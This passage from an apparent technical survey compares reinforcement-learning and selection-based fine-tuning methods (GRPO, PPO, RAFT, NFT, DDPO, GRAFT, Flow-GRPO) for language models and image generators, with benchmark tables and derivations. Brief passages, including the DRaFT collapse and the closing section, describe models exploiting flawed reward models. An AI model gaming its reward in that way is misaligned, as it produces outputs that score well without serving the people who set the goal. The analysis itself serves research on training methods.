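| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 8.5 | 62.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 |
| Both, with correct answers at one tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 10.6 | 62.0 |

The model that never trained on a correct answer came within a point of GRPO on all three benchmarks. Its entropy stayed close to the starting model's, while training on correct answers alone made entropy drop quickly, as in the RAFT++ experiment. Entropy under PPO and GRPO was between the two. The loss of variety matters when a model gets many attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, the correct-only model solved 91.2 percent of MATH, compared with 96.9 percent for the starting model.

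The difference was larger with Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or after long reasoning. In its reasoning mode, the model solved 94.5 percent of MATH problems. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to see which methods would bring out this existing skill. The model reached 94.0 percent with training on wrong answers and 93.9 percent with GRPO, but it did not improve with training on correct answers. The researchers suggest that rewarding the model's usual way of answering entrenched it and suppressed a better one.

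However, accuracy declined after several hundred updates on wrong answers alone, but not when correct answers were included at a tenth of their original weight. This fits Le Roux and colleagues' finding that accuracy peaked when correct answers carried only a small share of the total weight.

### Problems on which every answer is wrong

When all four sampled answers to a problem are wrong, GRPO ignores the problem because every advantage is zero. REINFORCE without a baseline gives each answer a weight of −1, so the update makes those answers less likely without identifying a better one. Xiong and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing REINFORCE one step at a time, using the LLaMA model.

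Removing problems whose sampled answers were all wrong raised the training reward far more than removing those whose answers were all correct. Removing both kinds, which Xiong and colleagues call Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly more reward and steadier entropy. Reinforce-Rej matched GRPO's accuracy on both models and improved more for a given distance from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes mainly from discarding the all-wrong problems.

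One of their results is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Subtracting each problem's average reward also gives answers zero weight when every answer to the problem is wrong, yet this change didn't raise the training reward, and it moved the policy further from the starting model. It also changes the weights for problems with both correct and wrong answers. With one correct answer out of four, REINFORCE gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer −1, while subtracting the average gives 1.5 and −0.5. How the answers to these mixed problems are weighted may therefore matter as well as the filter.

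RAFT applies this filter automatically, because it has nothing to train on when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. The filter can therefore explain GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, but not its advantage over RAFT.

Differences in where the wrong answers came from probably explain why training only on wrong answers worked, while problems with no correct samples did harm. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve most MATH problems, so with eight samples per problem, most of its mistakes would have been on problems it sometimes got right. The LLaMA model averaged 13 percent on the test benchmarks. If it solved every training problem at that rate, all four samples would be wrong on 57 percent of them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier research in which a model learned substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

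### Whether GRPO is filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO with a verifier reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning. All tokens in an answer receive the same advantage, and the only reward comes at the end, so the model effectively makes one decision, which answer to write. All correct answers to a problem share one advantage, and all wrong answers another. If we leave out the KL penalty and assume that no ratio reaches the clipping limits, GRPO raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend only on the success rate.

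When two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The simplified version uses 1 and −1. Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. All methods sampled from the current policy. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

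| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, with equal weights | 55.7 | 76.4 | 37.9 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 78.2 | 37.7 | 71.4 |

The equal-weight version was close to GRPO in three of the four cases but 5.5 points behind on Countdown with the larger model. It also came within 1.3 points of GRPO on GSM8K for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO's weighting therefore seems to matter little on easy mathematics and may matter more on harder puzzles.

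The equal-weight method is supervised fine-tuning only in a loose sense. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it lowers the probability of some examples and needs fresh samples, probability ratios and clipping. It also discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, which makes it almost the same as Reinforce-Rej. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can be simplified, but it doesn't show that imitating successes is enough. The correct-only version, which is much closer to RAFT, scored 18 points lower than GRPO on Countdown with the 1.5B model, but 6 points higher with the 0.5B model.

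Learning from wrong answers also has limits, because penalties shift probability towards other answers the model was already likely to give, which helps only if some of those are correct. On GSM8K, the smaller model probably failed at first because of the answer format, since its score rose from almost zero to 55 percent without training on a single correct answer. On Countdown, penalties alone never produced a working method. Llama-3.2-1B scored zero there before training and after training with every method tested on it, including GRPO.

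Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from wrong answers that is closer to supervised training. If the old policy solves a problem with probability $p$, it is a mixture of its correct and wrong answers:

$$\pi_{\text{old}}=p\,\pi^{+}+(1-p)\,\pi^{-}.$$

The goal is to learn $\pi^+$, the distribution of correct answers. Solving for $\pi^-$ expresses the distribution of wrong answers in terms of the policy in training, so maximum likelihood on wrong answers also trains that policy. With $R=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the loss for a wrong answer is

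$$-\log\frac{1-pR}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.25$, this loss is 0 when $R=1$ and falls to −0.29 as the wrong answer's probability approaches 0. It can't fall further, so the method avoids the endless push against wrong answers that can make uncorrected REINFORCE collapse. With a suitable weight for each problem and one update per batch, the method's gradient is identical to GRPO's.

On Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the method clearly outperformed fine-tuning on correct answers alone and matched or beat GRPO. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised methods had lagged behind reinforcement learning in training with fresh samples largely because they ignored incorrect answers.

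### A preregistered comparison on number puzzles

Chaudhry tested whether a supervised method could match GRPO when given the same problems and verifier, and recorded the hypotheses, predictions and criteria for success before training began. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then compute a single number such as a sum or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA.

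The experiments used three sets of training problems. The easy set had 100 problems that the starting model usually solved. The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems. The curated set kept the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts, since these are the ones that can give GRPO something to learn from.

For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the starting model wrote 192 solutions to each problem and was then trained on every correct one. GRPO also drew an average of 192 solutions per problem for the easy and mixed sets, but over 300 steps, sampling from the current policy each time. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning on each set and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the simpler method is unlikely to explain the result. The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three runs. The starting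 model scored 67.3 percent.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead | Equal number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | Yes |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | Yes |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | No |

The original plan included only the curated comparison. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, but they show that GRPO's lead did not depend on its larger number of samples for the curated set.

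The limit of 4,352 tokens could have affected the gap, because the verifier marked unfinished answers as wrong. This worked against GRPO, whose models wrote longer answers. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every unfinished answer from the fine-tuned models counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong. On a set of harder puzzles, however, between a fifth and over half of GRPO's answers were unfinished, too many for a reliable comparison.

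Fine-tuning barely improved on the starting model, so GRPO's lead over fine-tuning is about as large as GRPO's entire gain over that model. This result is much weaker than RAFT's on mathematics. However, fine-tuning used less compute. On the mixed set, training took 7.0 GPU-hours, compared with 27.1 for GRPO, although the 7.0 excludes the initial sampling and another 22.1 hours spent trying other settings.

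### What could explain the difference

The two studies used such different versions of the supervised method that their results are compatible.

| | Xiong and colleagues | *Is it RL or Data?* |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | About 860,000 | 73 or 100 |
| New samples for fine-tuning | Every round | Once, or three times in an extra test |
| Samples per problem each time | 4 | 192, or 64 in the extra test |
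| GRPO's lead over correct-only training | 2.5 to 4.0 points (RAFT), 0.2 to 0.8 (RAFT++) | 8.4 to 10.9 points, or 7.7 in the extra test |

**How often the policy draws new samples** is the only cause that Chaudhry tested directly. In the extra test, fine-tuning ran for three rounds on the curated problems, with new samples from the improved model before the second and third. Accuracy rose from 66.9 to 70.1 percent, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The three-round version also made more updates and trained on more correct solutions, so fresher samples may not account for the whole gain. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, and nobody ran the supervised method with that many refreshes on these puzzles.

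The mixed set had 84 correct solutions per solvable problem, so four passes over it trained the model on each of these problems more than 300 times. Memorization is therefore much more likely than in the mathematics experiment, which used 1,024 problems per round and would need about 840 rounds to use up its collection. GRPO improved the model with the same 100 problems, so a small set does not prevent learning. But it may hurt a method that reuses old solutions more than one that generates new ones. Neither study varied the number of problems while keeping everything else fixed.

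**Easy and hard problems.** Hard problems made up 34 percent of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept for fine-tuning, or 7.5 percent, because each problem contributes solutions in proportion to its success rate. A problem with a 90 percent success rate therefore has 18 times as much influence as one with a 5 percent rate. Under GRPO, the total weight of a problem's correct answers is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.30 at a 90 percent success rate and 0.22 at 5 percent.

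GRPO also stops training on problems once the policy always solves them. On the mixed set, the share of sampled groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29 percent early in training to 61–70 percent at the end. GRPO's gains were largest on hard test problems, where it raised accuracy from 29 to 58 percent, while fine-tuning on the same set brought no clear improvement.

A limit on the number of solutions per problem, like the one in ReST-EM, might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test it. It could hardly have closed the gap entirely, since GRPO led by 8.4 points even when both methods trained only on easy problems, and that training still raised GRPO's accuracy on hard test problems to 40.7 percent. Chaudhry had also predicted that fine-tuning on the curated set would close most of the gap, but it scored 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning on the mixed set.

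Other researchers have isolated the effect of training on failed samples, though not on these puzzles. Samineni and colleagues used fresh samples for all methods and found that adding wrong answers to correct ones changed accuracy by −6 to +12 points. Chen and colleagues also held the sampling method fixed and found a clear benefit from failed samples. Failed samples therefore probably contribute to GRPO's lead, but their share of the remaining 7.7 points is unknown. GRPO also used more samples than fine-tuning on the curated set and a learning rate five times as high, which could account for some of the gap.

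### Agents that act over many steps

An agent takes a series of actions, such as clicks and searches, and is checked for success only at the end. Fine-tuning on successful runs therefore reinforces every action in them, including pointless ones. In *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024), this method did worse than DPO on successful and failed actions in WebShop, a simulated online store. But the DPO version also used tree search and an AI critic to choose its training pairs, so training on failures may not fully explain the difference.

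*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, using models with 4 billion parameters trained to carry out tasks on real websites. The models were first briefly fine-tuned on 412 successful runs by a larger model, and both methods then sampled from the current policy. Success fell below 30 percent with fine-tuning on successful runs but passed 50 percent with GRPO, so fresh samples were not enough to make imitation competitive here.

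The test was not entirely even, because the imitation run lacked a step that discards tasks whose attempts all succeed or all fail. An AI judge decided which attempts had succeeded, since most web tasks have no answer that a program can check.

The ranking of policy-gradient methods can also change when a task takes many steps. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), on WebShop and a box-pushing puzzle, PPO either performed about as well as GRPO or stayed stable where GRPO collapsed. A version of PPO that estimated one advantage for each turn did even better in most cases. This supports the suspicion that a critic is more useful when a task has intermediate steps than when the model writes one answer. GRPO's lead over PPO on mathematics may therefore not apply to agents.

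In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained software agents on runs that a reward model had selected using written criteria for good and bad behavior. This reduced undesirable habits and led to more passed tests than selecting runs by final test results alone. For long tasks, an accurate pass or fail result may still be a poor guide to which runs are worth imitating.

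### From correct answers to human preferences

Two of the findings agree with the experiments on human preferences. Training on fresh samples helps, as it did for DPO on chat, and learning from worse outputs usually helps, as RLOO's lead over RAFT suggested. The drop in entropy from rewarding only good samples should occur with both kinds of reward, because it follows from how the model computes probabilities.

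The results on wrong answers are harder to transfer to learned reward models. Their scores have no natural cutoff between right and wrong, so training only on "bad" answers could penalize good ones that scored below average. Discarding problems where every sampled answer is wrong has no direct equivalent either, since a learned reward model rarely gives every answer the same score. If two equally poor answers score 0.50 and 0.52, GRPO subtracts the average of 0.51, divides by the standard deviation of 0.01 and assigns them advantages of −1 and 1. A difference that may be due to reward model error then influences training as much as a real difference between right and wrong.

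The best time to stop training may also depend on the source of the reward. A method can keep improving for hundreds of rounds with a reliable verifier, which gives GRPO time to overtake RAFT++. Developers often have to stop earlier when they use a reward model, because the policy begins to exploit the reward model's errors. RAFT++'s fast start could be more valuable in that case, but Xiong and colleagues did not test it with a learned reward.

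The choice of models also limits how far the results generalize. Most of these experiments used Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhu and colleagues caution that these models already had unusually strong reasoning skills. The failures on Countdown suggest that a model with weaker reasoning skills may need correct examples more.

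## Experiments with image generators

All the methods so far adjust the log-probability of a whole output, which a language model computes exactly by summing the log-probabilities of the tokens. Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, and the probability of a finished picture is impractical to compute. Policy-gradient methods therefore have to train on the individual steps, which takes a lot of computation for each image. Fine-tuning on selected images avoids this because it uses the same loss that originally trained the generator. RAFT trained about fifty times faster than a policy gradient on one small task, but in other early experiments policy gradients obtained more reward.

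### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts from images with captions. The software mixes each clean image $x_0$ with random noise to produce a noisy version $x_t$, where $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to $T$ (nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy version, the noise level and the caption $c$, and learns to predict a slightly cleaner image. The denoising loss is the squared distance between its prediction $\mu_\theta$ and the correct answer $\tilde\mu_t$, which is a weighted average of the clean and noisy images:

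$$L_{\text{denoise}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\mu_t-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\big].$$

To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network repeatedly, often about 50 times. Many samplers add a little fresh noise at each step, so the next state follows a normal distribution around the prediction:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

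Multiplying these step probabilities gives the probability of one path from noise to image. But many different paths can end in the same image, so the probability of the image itself is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T.$$

Computing the probability that a diffusion model generates a given image requires integrating over all the intermediate noisy images that could have led to it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, represents a 512 by 512 pixel image with 16,384 numbers, so with 50 steps the integral has roughly 800,000 dimensions. A language model needs no such integral, because a text's tokens are a complete record of how the model wrote it.

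The KL penalty has the same problem, since it compares the probabilities of finished outputs under two models. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, explain that developers either leave the penalty out or compare the paths the two models take to an image. The divergence between paths is an upper bound on the divergence between images, and it can be large even when two models produce the same images by different paths.

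### DDPO: treating each denoising step as an action

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the integral with a method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). They treat the prompt and the current noisy image as the situation and the next, less noisy image as the action. The reward arrives only when the image is finished. The policy gradient then needs only the step probabilities:

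$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

Because each step is normally distributed, its log-probability is $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ plus a constant. Training on a good image therefore moves each predicted mean $\mu_\theta$ towards the step the sampler took, while training on a bad image moves it away if a baseline is subtracted from the reward. The noise added at each step provides exploration, as random token choices do in text generation.

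One version of DDPO makes a single update per batch, like REINFORCE. Another reuses each batch for several updates, applying PPO's probability ratios and clipping to each denoising step. The second version obtained slightly higher reward in the experiments.

Training on every step takes a lot of computation because each image takes many steps. Generating an image in 50 steps takes 50 passes through the network. To train on all of them, the software has to run each step again and compute gradients, which takes about three times the computation of a plain pass. The total is equivalent to about 200 plain passes per image.

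### Why selected images need only the denoising loss

After a reward model picks the best images, developers use them as a new training set. As in pretraining, they add a random amount of fresh noise to each image and train the network to remove it. This training doesn't need the intermediate steps that produced the image, so developers can use any sampler, including ones without random steps.

Suppose RAFT generates four images for a prompt and trains on the best one at ten noise levels. Generation takes 200 passes and training takes the equivalent of 30, for a total of 230. DDPO needs 800 for four images. By this estimate, RAFT needs about 3.5 times less computation than DDPO per generated image, and any larger saving has to come from generating fewer images.

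Black and colleagues object that the denoising loss is derived from only a bound on the log-likelihood. The theory connecting reward-weighted likelihood training with reinforcement learning therefore applies only approximately. Anil and colleagues consider the selected images separately from the training loss. They prove that the distribution of these images exactly solves a KL-penalized reward problem, whichever model generated them. The penalty applies to finished images, and a policy gradient can't compute it directly. Both arguments are correct. Selection provides the right target without any likelihoods, but a network that fits the target imperfectly may do worse than the likelihood theory suggests.

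### RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Dong and colleagues used RAFT to try to restore Stable Diffusion 1.5's ability to make good images at 256 by 256 pixels. Stable Diffusion's developers first trained it at that size and then moved to higher resolutions, after which version 1.5 struggled at the original size. Dong and colleagues used ten one-word prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog", from the image dataset CIFAR-10. The reward came from a program that predicts how attractive people will find an image. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen.

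On the training prompts, RAFT raised the average aesthetic score from 4.63 to 6.14. It also raised the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 23.4 to 27.3. Dong and colleagues report that images also improved for unseen prompts from the larger dataset CIFAR-100, on which the original model had scored 4.64 for aesthetics and 21.6 on CLIP.

In this experiment, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 5.76 and a CLIP score of 30.2, both well above the original model's. DDPO's CLIP score was also higher than the 27.3 that RAFT reached on its training prompts. RAFT's advantage was training time, which was 8.4 minutes on one A40 graphics processor, compared with 415 minutes for DDPO.

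The claim of a fifty-fold saving comes from the ratio of these times, which is 49. If selection saves a factor of 3.5 per image and the software was equally efficient, DDPO must have generated about 14 times as many images. This factor of 14 depends on when each run stopped and how well its settings suited the task. A fair comparison would use the time each method took to reach the same score.

The task also favored imitation. The model could once draw at this size, so some of its samples were probably good enough to copy, and ten simple prompts don't require much variety. The experiment is good evidence that RAFT can repair a narrow weakness in minutes, but it doesn't show that the fifty-fold saving holds for image generators in general.

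### Where policy gradients won in 2023

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which fine-tunes a model on its own images and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. A simpler version kept only images with rewards above a threshold, so it closely resembles RAFT. Both versions alternated between sampling and training for several rounds.

The team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three rewards. The first was higher for images with smaller files after JPEG compression, and the second was higher for those with larger files. Captions rarely mention file size, so a user can't ask for it in a prompt. The third was an aesthetic score from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. The prompts were animal names, with 398 animals for the file-size rewards and 45 common animals for the aesthetic reward.

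DDPO obtained clearly more reward than both alternatives on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. The two alternatives performed similarly, so using a filter instead of continuous weights made little difference. DDPO's advantage is direct evidence against imitation, but the experiment doesn't quite test RAFT, because the filter used one threshold for every prompt. An animal whose pictures rarely compress well would therefore contribute few training images, whereas RAFT would have kept the best picture of each animal. Counting scored images also ignores the extra computation DDPO needs to train on each image, although this is reasonable when the reward takes a lot of time or resources to compute.

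DPOK, another policy-gradient method from 2023, added a KL penalty on the denoising path. It generally did better than supervised fine-tuning on both prompt alignment and image quality. Black and colleagues point out that DPOK's experiments used a single preference reward and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. In their own direct comparison, DDPO did better than DPOK.

Black and colleagues also used DDPO to improve how well images matched unusual prompts. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured the similarity between the description and the prompt. The original model never succeeded at some prompts. Training only on "a dolphin riding a bike", for example, would have given DDPO no successes to reinforce, but the model improved at that prompt by learning from related ones. Fine-tuning on the best-scoring images could benefit from the same transfer,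 but the team ran only DDPO on this task.

The exact numbers from this period should be treated with some caution. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) attributes the results in the original DDPO paper to a buggy implementation. It reports corrected figures from Black and colleagues, which put DDPO's aesthetic score at 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025), DDPO raised the score of a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 5.95 to 7.06 on animal prompts, while a method that ranks intermediate steps reached 7.60. There is therefore good evidence that DDPO can raise an aesthetic score on a narrow set of prompts.

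*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that DDPO was stable with 45 prompts but not with much larger collections. A likely cause is the baseline, the average reward with which DDPO compares each image. With few prompts, DDPO can use the average for the image's own prompt. When almost every image in a batch has a different prompt, it has to use the average over all of them, so an ordinary image for an easy prompt counts as a success. RAFT and GRPO avoid this by drawing several samples for each prompt.

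### Backpropagation through the reward

Image generators allow a third approach that language models lack. A denoising step is a smooth calculation on numbers, with no discrete choice of a token, and many reward models are neural networks. The software can therefore trace the score back through the reward model and the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\,r(x_0,c)=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}.$$

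Policy gradient methods use one score per image, whereas the gradient of the reward shows how changing each part of the image would affect that score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports that DRaFT, its version of training with the reward gradient, substantially outperformed earlier methods, including DDPO, across a range of rewards.

The approach requires software to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every step it differentiates. The reward must also be differentiable, which rules out direct human ratings, the size of a JPEG file and programs that count the objects in a picture. An exact gradient makes the reward model easier to exploit. In one DRaFT run, the generator collapsed to a single kind of high-scoring image.

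### GRAFT: choosing how strictly to select

The newer work on selection starts with a general rule. If software draws samples from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ and accepts some of them, the accepted samples follow the distribution

$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x).$$

This has the same form as the exact solution of the RLHF objective, with $\log\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)$ in place of $r/\beta$. Anil and colleagues call fine-tuning on such samples GRAFT (generalized rejection sampling fine-tuning). It covers the best-of-n rule described above, classical rejection sampling, and rules that keep the top $K$ of $M$ images.

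Keeping the best of 4 images produces quite different training data from keeping the top 10 of 100. The table shows how many times more common an image becomes after selection, depending on where its reward ranks among the reference model's images.

| Percentile of the image's reward | Best of 4 | Top 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| 90th | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 80th | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| 50th | 0.5 | Almost 0 |

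The top-10 rule removes nearly all images outside the top tenth and treats those well inside it almost equally. It also supplies ten different images per prompt, which should help preserve some variety.

When rewards are 1 or 0, a filter can also remove duplicates. When Anil and colleagues trained a generator of small molecules, they rewarded only chemically stable molecules and kept one copy of each, however often the model produced it. This gave rare stable molecules more influence on training, much as RFT did for distinct solutions.

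### P-GRAFT: training only the early steps

Partial GRAFT, or P-GRAFT, generates complete images, scores them and saves an intermediate state of each accepted image. It then fine-tunes the model only on the steps from pure noise to that state. To generate a new image, the fine-tuned model runs the early steps and the original model runs the rest. With LoRA, switching to the original model only requires turning off the added matrices.

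The best place to switch depends on two opposing effects. One is that selecting on earlier states gives a noisier signal, because the remaining steps can still raise or lower the final reward. In Anil and colleagues' experiments on molecules, the state halfway through denoising explained only 2 percent of the variance in whether the finished molecule would be stable. After three quarters of the steps, it explained 37 percent.

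The early denoising steps are easier to learn than the last ones. Near pure noise, the correct denoising direction is almost the same for any set of images because the noise hides their details. Anil and colleagues prove that the remaining difference shrinks exponentially as noise increases. The last steps depend on fine detail, which a small set of selected images may not represent well.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to follow its prompts more closely, using as the reward VQAScore, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The next table shows VQAScore, scaled to 100, after training on the prompts in GenAI-Bench. GRAFT and P-GRAFT kept the top 10 of 100 images. The other two columns use prompts from different benchmarks. SDXL is a later version of Stable Diffusion without this training.

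| Model | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| SDXL | 69.7 | 73.0 | 73.9 |
| DDPO | 65.7 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| GRAFT | 70.5 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| P-GRAFT, first quarter of the steps | 69.5 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| P-GRAFT, first half | 71.0 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| P-GRAFT, first three quarters | 71.9 | 76.1 | 81.0 |

Most of the improvement came from selection. Restricting training to the first three quarters of the steps added 0.4 to 1.4 points. Training only the late steps worked much worse than training the early ones. Both methods performed well on prompts outside the training set. When Anil and colleagues trained on T2I-CompBench++ instead and kept the best of 4 images, the methods ranked in nearly the same order.

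The partial version, P-GRAFT, made a bigger difference for molecules. Ordinary GRAFT raised the share of stable molecules only from 90.5 to 90.8 percent, although it used nine times as many samples. P-GRAFT raised it to 92.6 percent, which cut the share of unstable molecules by about a fifth.

DDPO scored below the untrained model, even though it used more samples and computation than GRAFT. Anil and colleagues also tried other settings, including a KL penalty and a separate baseline for each prompt, without a significant gain over Stable Diffusion 2. DDPO can work on this family of models, since it raised the aesthetic score of the closely related version 2.1 by more than a point, but following varied prompts may be harder for it than making animals look attractive. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that GRAFT is better than DDPO at that task, but weak evidence against policy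 gradients in general. VQAScore was both the training reward and the test measure, so the results don't establish whether people would prefer the new images.

### GRPO for flow models

Many newer generators are flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. They learn a velocity $v$, the direction in which to move a noisy image. Generation follows the equation $dx/ds=v(x,s,c)$ as $s$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), with no randomness after the starting noise. This is a problem for policy gradients, which raise or lower the probability of each step's result, because each step has only one possible result.

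Flow-GRPO, introduced in 2025, solves this by replacing the deterministic path with a random one that produces the same distribution of images. For a noise strength $\sigma_s$, the new path follows

$$dx=\Big[v(x,s,c)+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{2}\nabla\log p_s(x)\Big]ds+\sigma_s\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is random noise and $p_s$ is the distribution of states at time $s$. The noise spreads the states out, and the extra term pulls them back towards likely ones by just enough to cancel the spread. The software can calculate this term from the velocity, so it needs no second network. Each step is now normally distributed, and GRPO can compare several images for one prompt and give every step of an image the same advantage.

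The second change reduces computation by using fewer denoising steps to generate training images, then returning to the full number once the model is in use. The training images can be rougher because they only need to be ranked by reward. Going from 40 steps to 10, for example, would remove three quarters of the network passes for both generating these images and training on them.

According to the *Diffusion Post Training Tutorial*, Flow-GRPO was the first method to bring GRPO to flow models, and it raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 percent. GenEval uses object detection to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions, so it resembles a verifier more than a model of human taste. These percentages are not comparable with the GRAFT results, which come from applying VQAScore to the GenEval prompts.

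DanceGRPO, also from 2025, applies the same conversion to both diffusion and flow models and extends it to video. It gives all the samples for a prompt the same starting noise, so that differences in reward come from the denoising steps. It trains on only some of those steps. In both methods, group baselines, which also replaced the critic in language models, let policy gradients work on much larger and more varied sets of prompts. This shows that DDPO's failures with varied prompts were not inherent in policy gradients.

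### DiffusionNFT: a supervised loss for good and bad images

DiffusionNFT, which Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, returns to the supervised loss but also learns from the bad images. It adapts NFT, the method that trains on wrong mathematical answers through the old policy's mixture of right and wrong ones. For each generated image, the software adds fresh noise and computes the velocity $v$ that leads back to the image. It then combines the old model's prediction with the new one's in two ways:

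$$v^{+}=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^{-}=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta.$$

Here $\beta$ controls the size of the change and is not a KL coefficient. With the reward $r$ scaled between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|v^{+}-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^{-}-v\|^2\big].$$

Training fits the first combination to good images and the second to bad images. Because $v_\theta$ has a negative sign in $v^{-}$, fitting the bad images pushes the model away from them.

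Suppose that at some noisy state, good images need a velocity of 3 and bad ones a velocity of 1. If they are equally common, the old model predicts 2. Fine-tuning on the good images alone would move the prediction to 3. With $\beta=1$, DiffusionNFT has the same target but also estimates it from the bad images, so it uses all its samples. With $\beta=0.5$, the target becomes 4, beyond the average of the good images. Fine-tuning on good images alone can't move the prediction past that average in a single round, which may help to explain why methods that also use failures improve faster.

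Training takes a similar amount of compute per image to RAFT, since the method needs only finished images and their scores. It doesn't store sampling paths or calculate probabilities, and it works with any sampler. It can also work without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and amplifies the difference between the two outputs.

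Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in direct comparisons. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised the GenEval score from 24 to 98 percent within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps and guidance to reach 95 percent. The starting score was only 24 percent because the model ran without guidance.

On these results, DiffusionNFT leads on tasks where a program can check the contents of an image. Both methods score close to the maximum on GenEval, so they differ mainly in how much training they need. Plain selection is still the simplest way to fix a narrow problem, and P-GRAFT shows that it can handle varied prompts too. However, Anil and colleagues compared P-GRAFT only with DDPO, so it is unclear how far it is from the best methods of 2025. The ranking is less certain for rewards that measure beauty or human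 preference, because a higher score may come from exploiting the reward model.

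## Measurements of reward hacking, lost diversity and forgetting

When a model scores higher on a learned reward, such as an aesthetic predictor for images, its outputs may have improved or it may be exploiting the reward's errors. Training can also make outputs less varied or weaken abilities the model had before. Selection only copies outputs the model already produces, but the measurements give little evidence that it causes less of these problems than a policy gradient. Both approaches exploit a flawed reward, and training only on good samples has reduced variety faster than GRPO. Forgetting seems to depend more on where the training samples come from than on the loss.

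### A gold reward model in place of people

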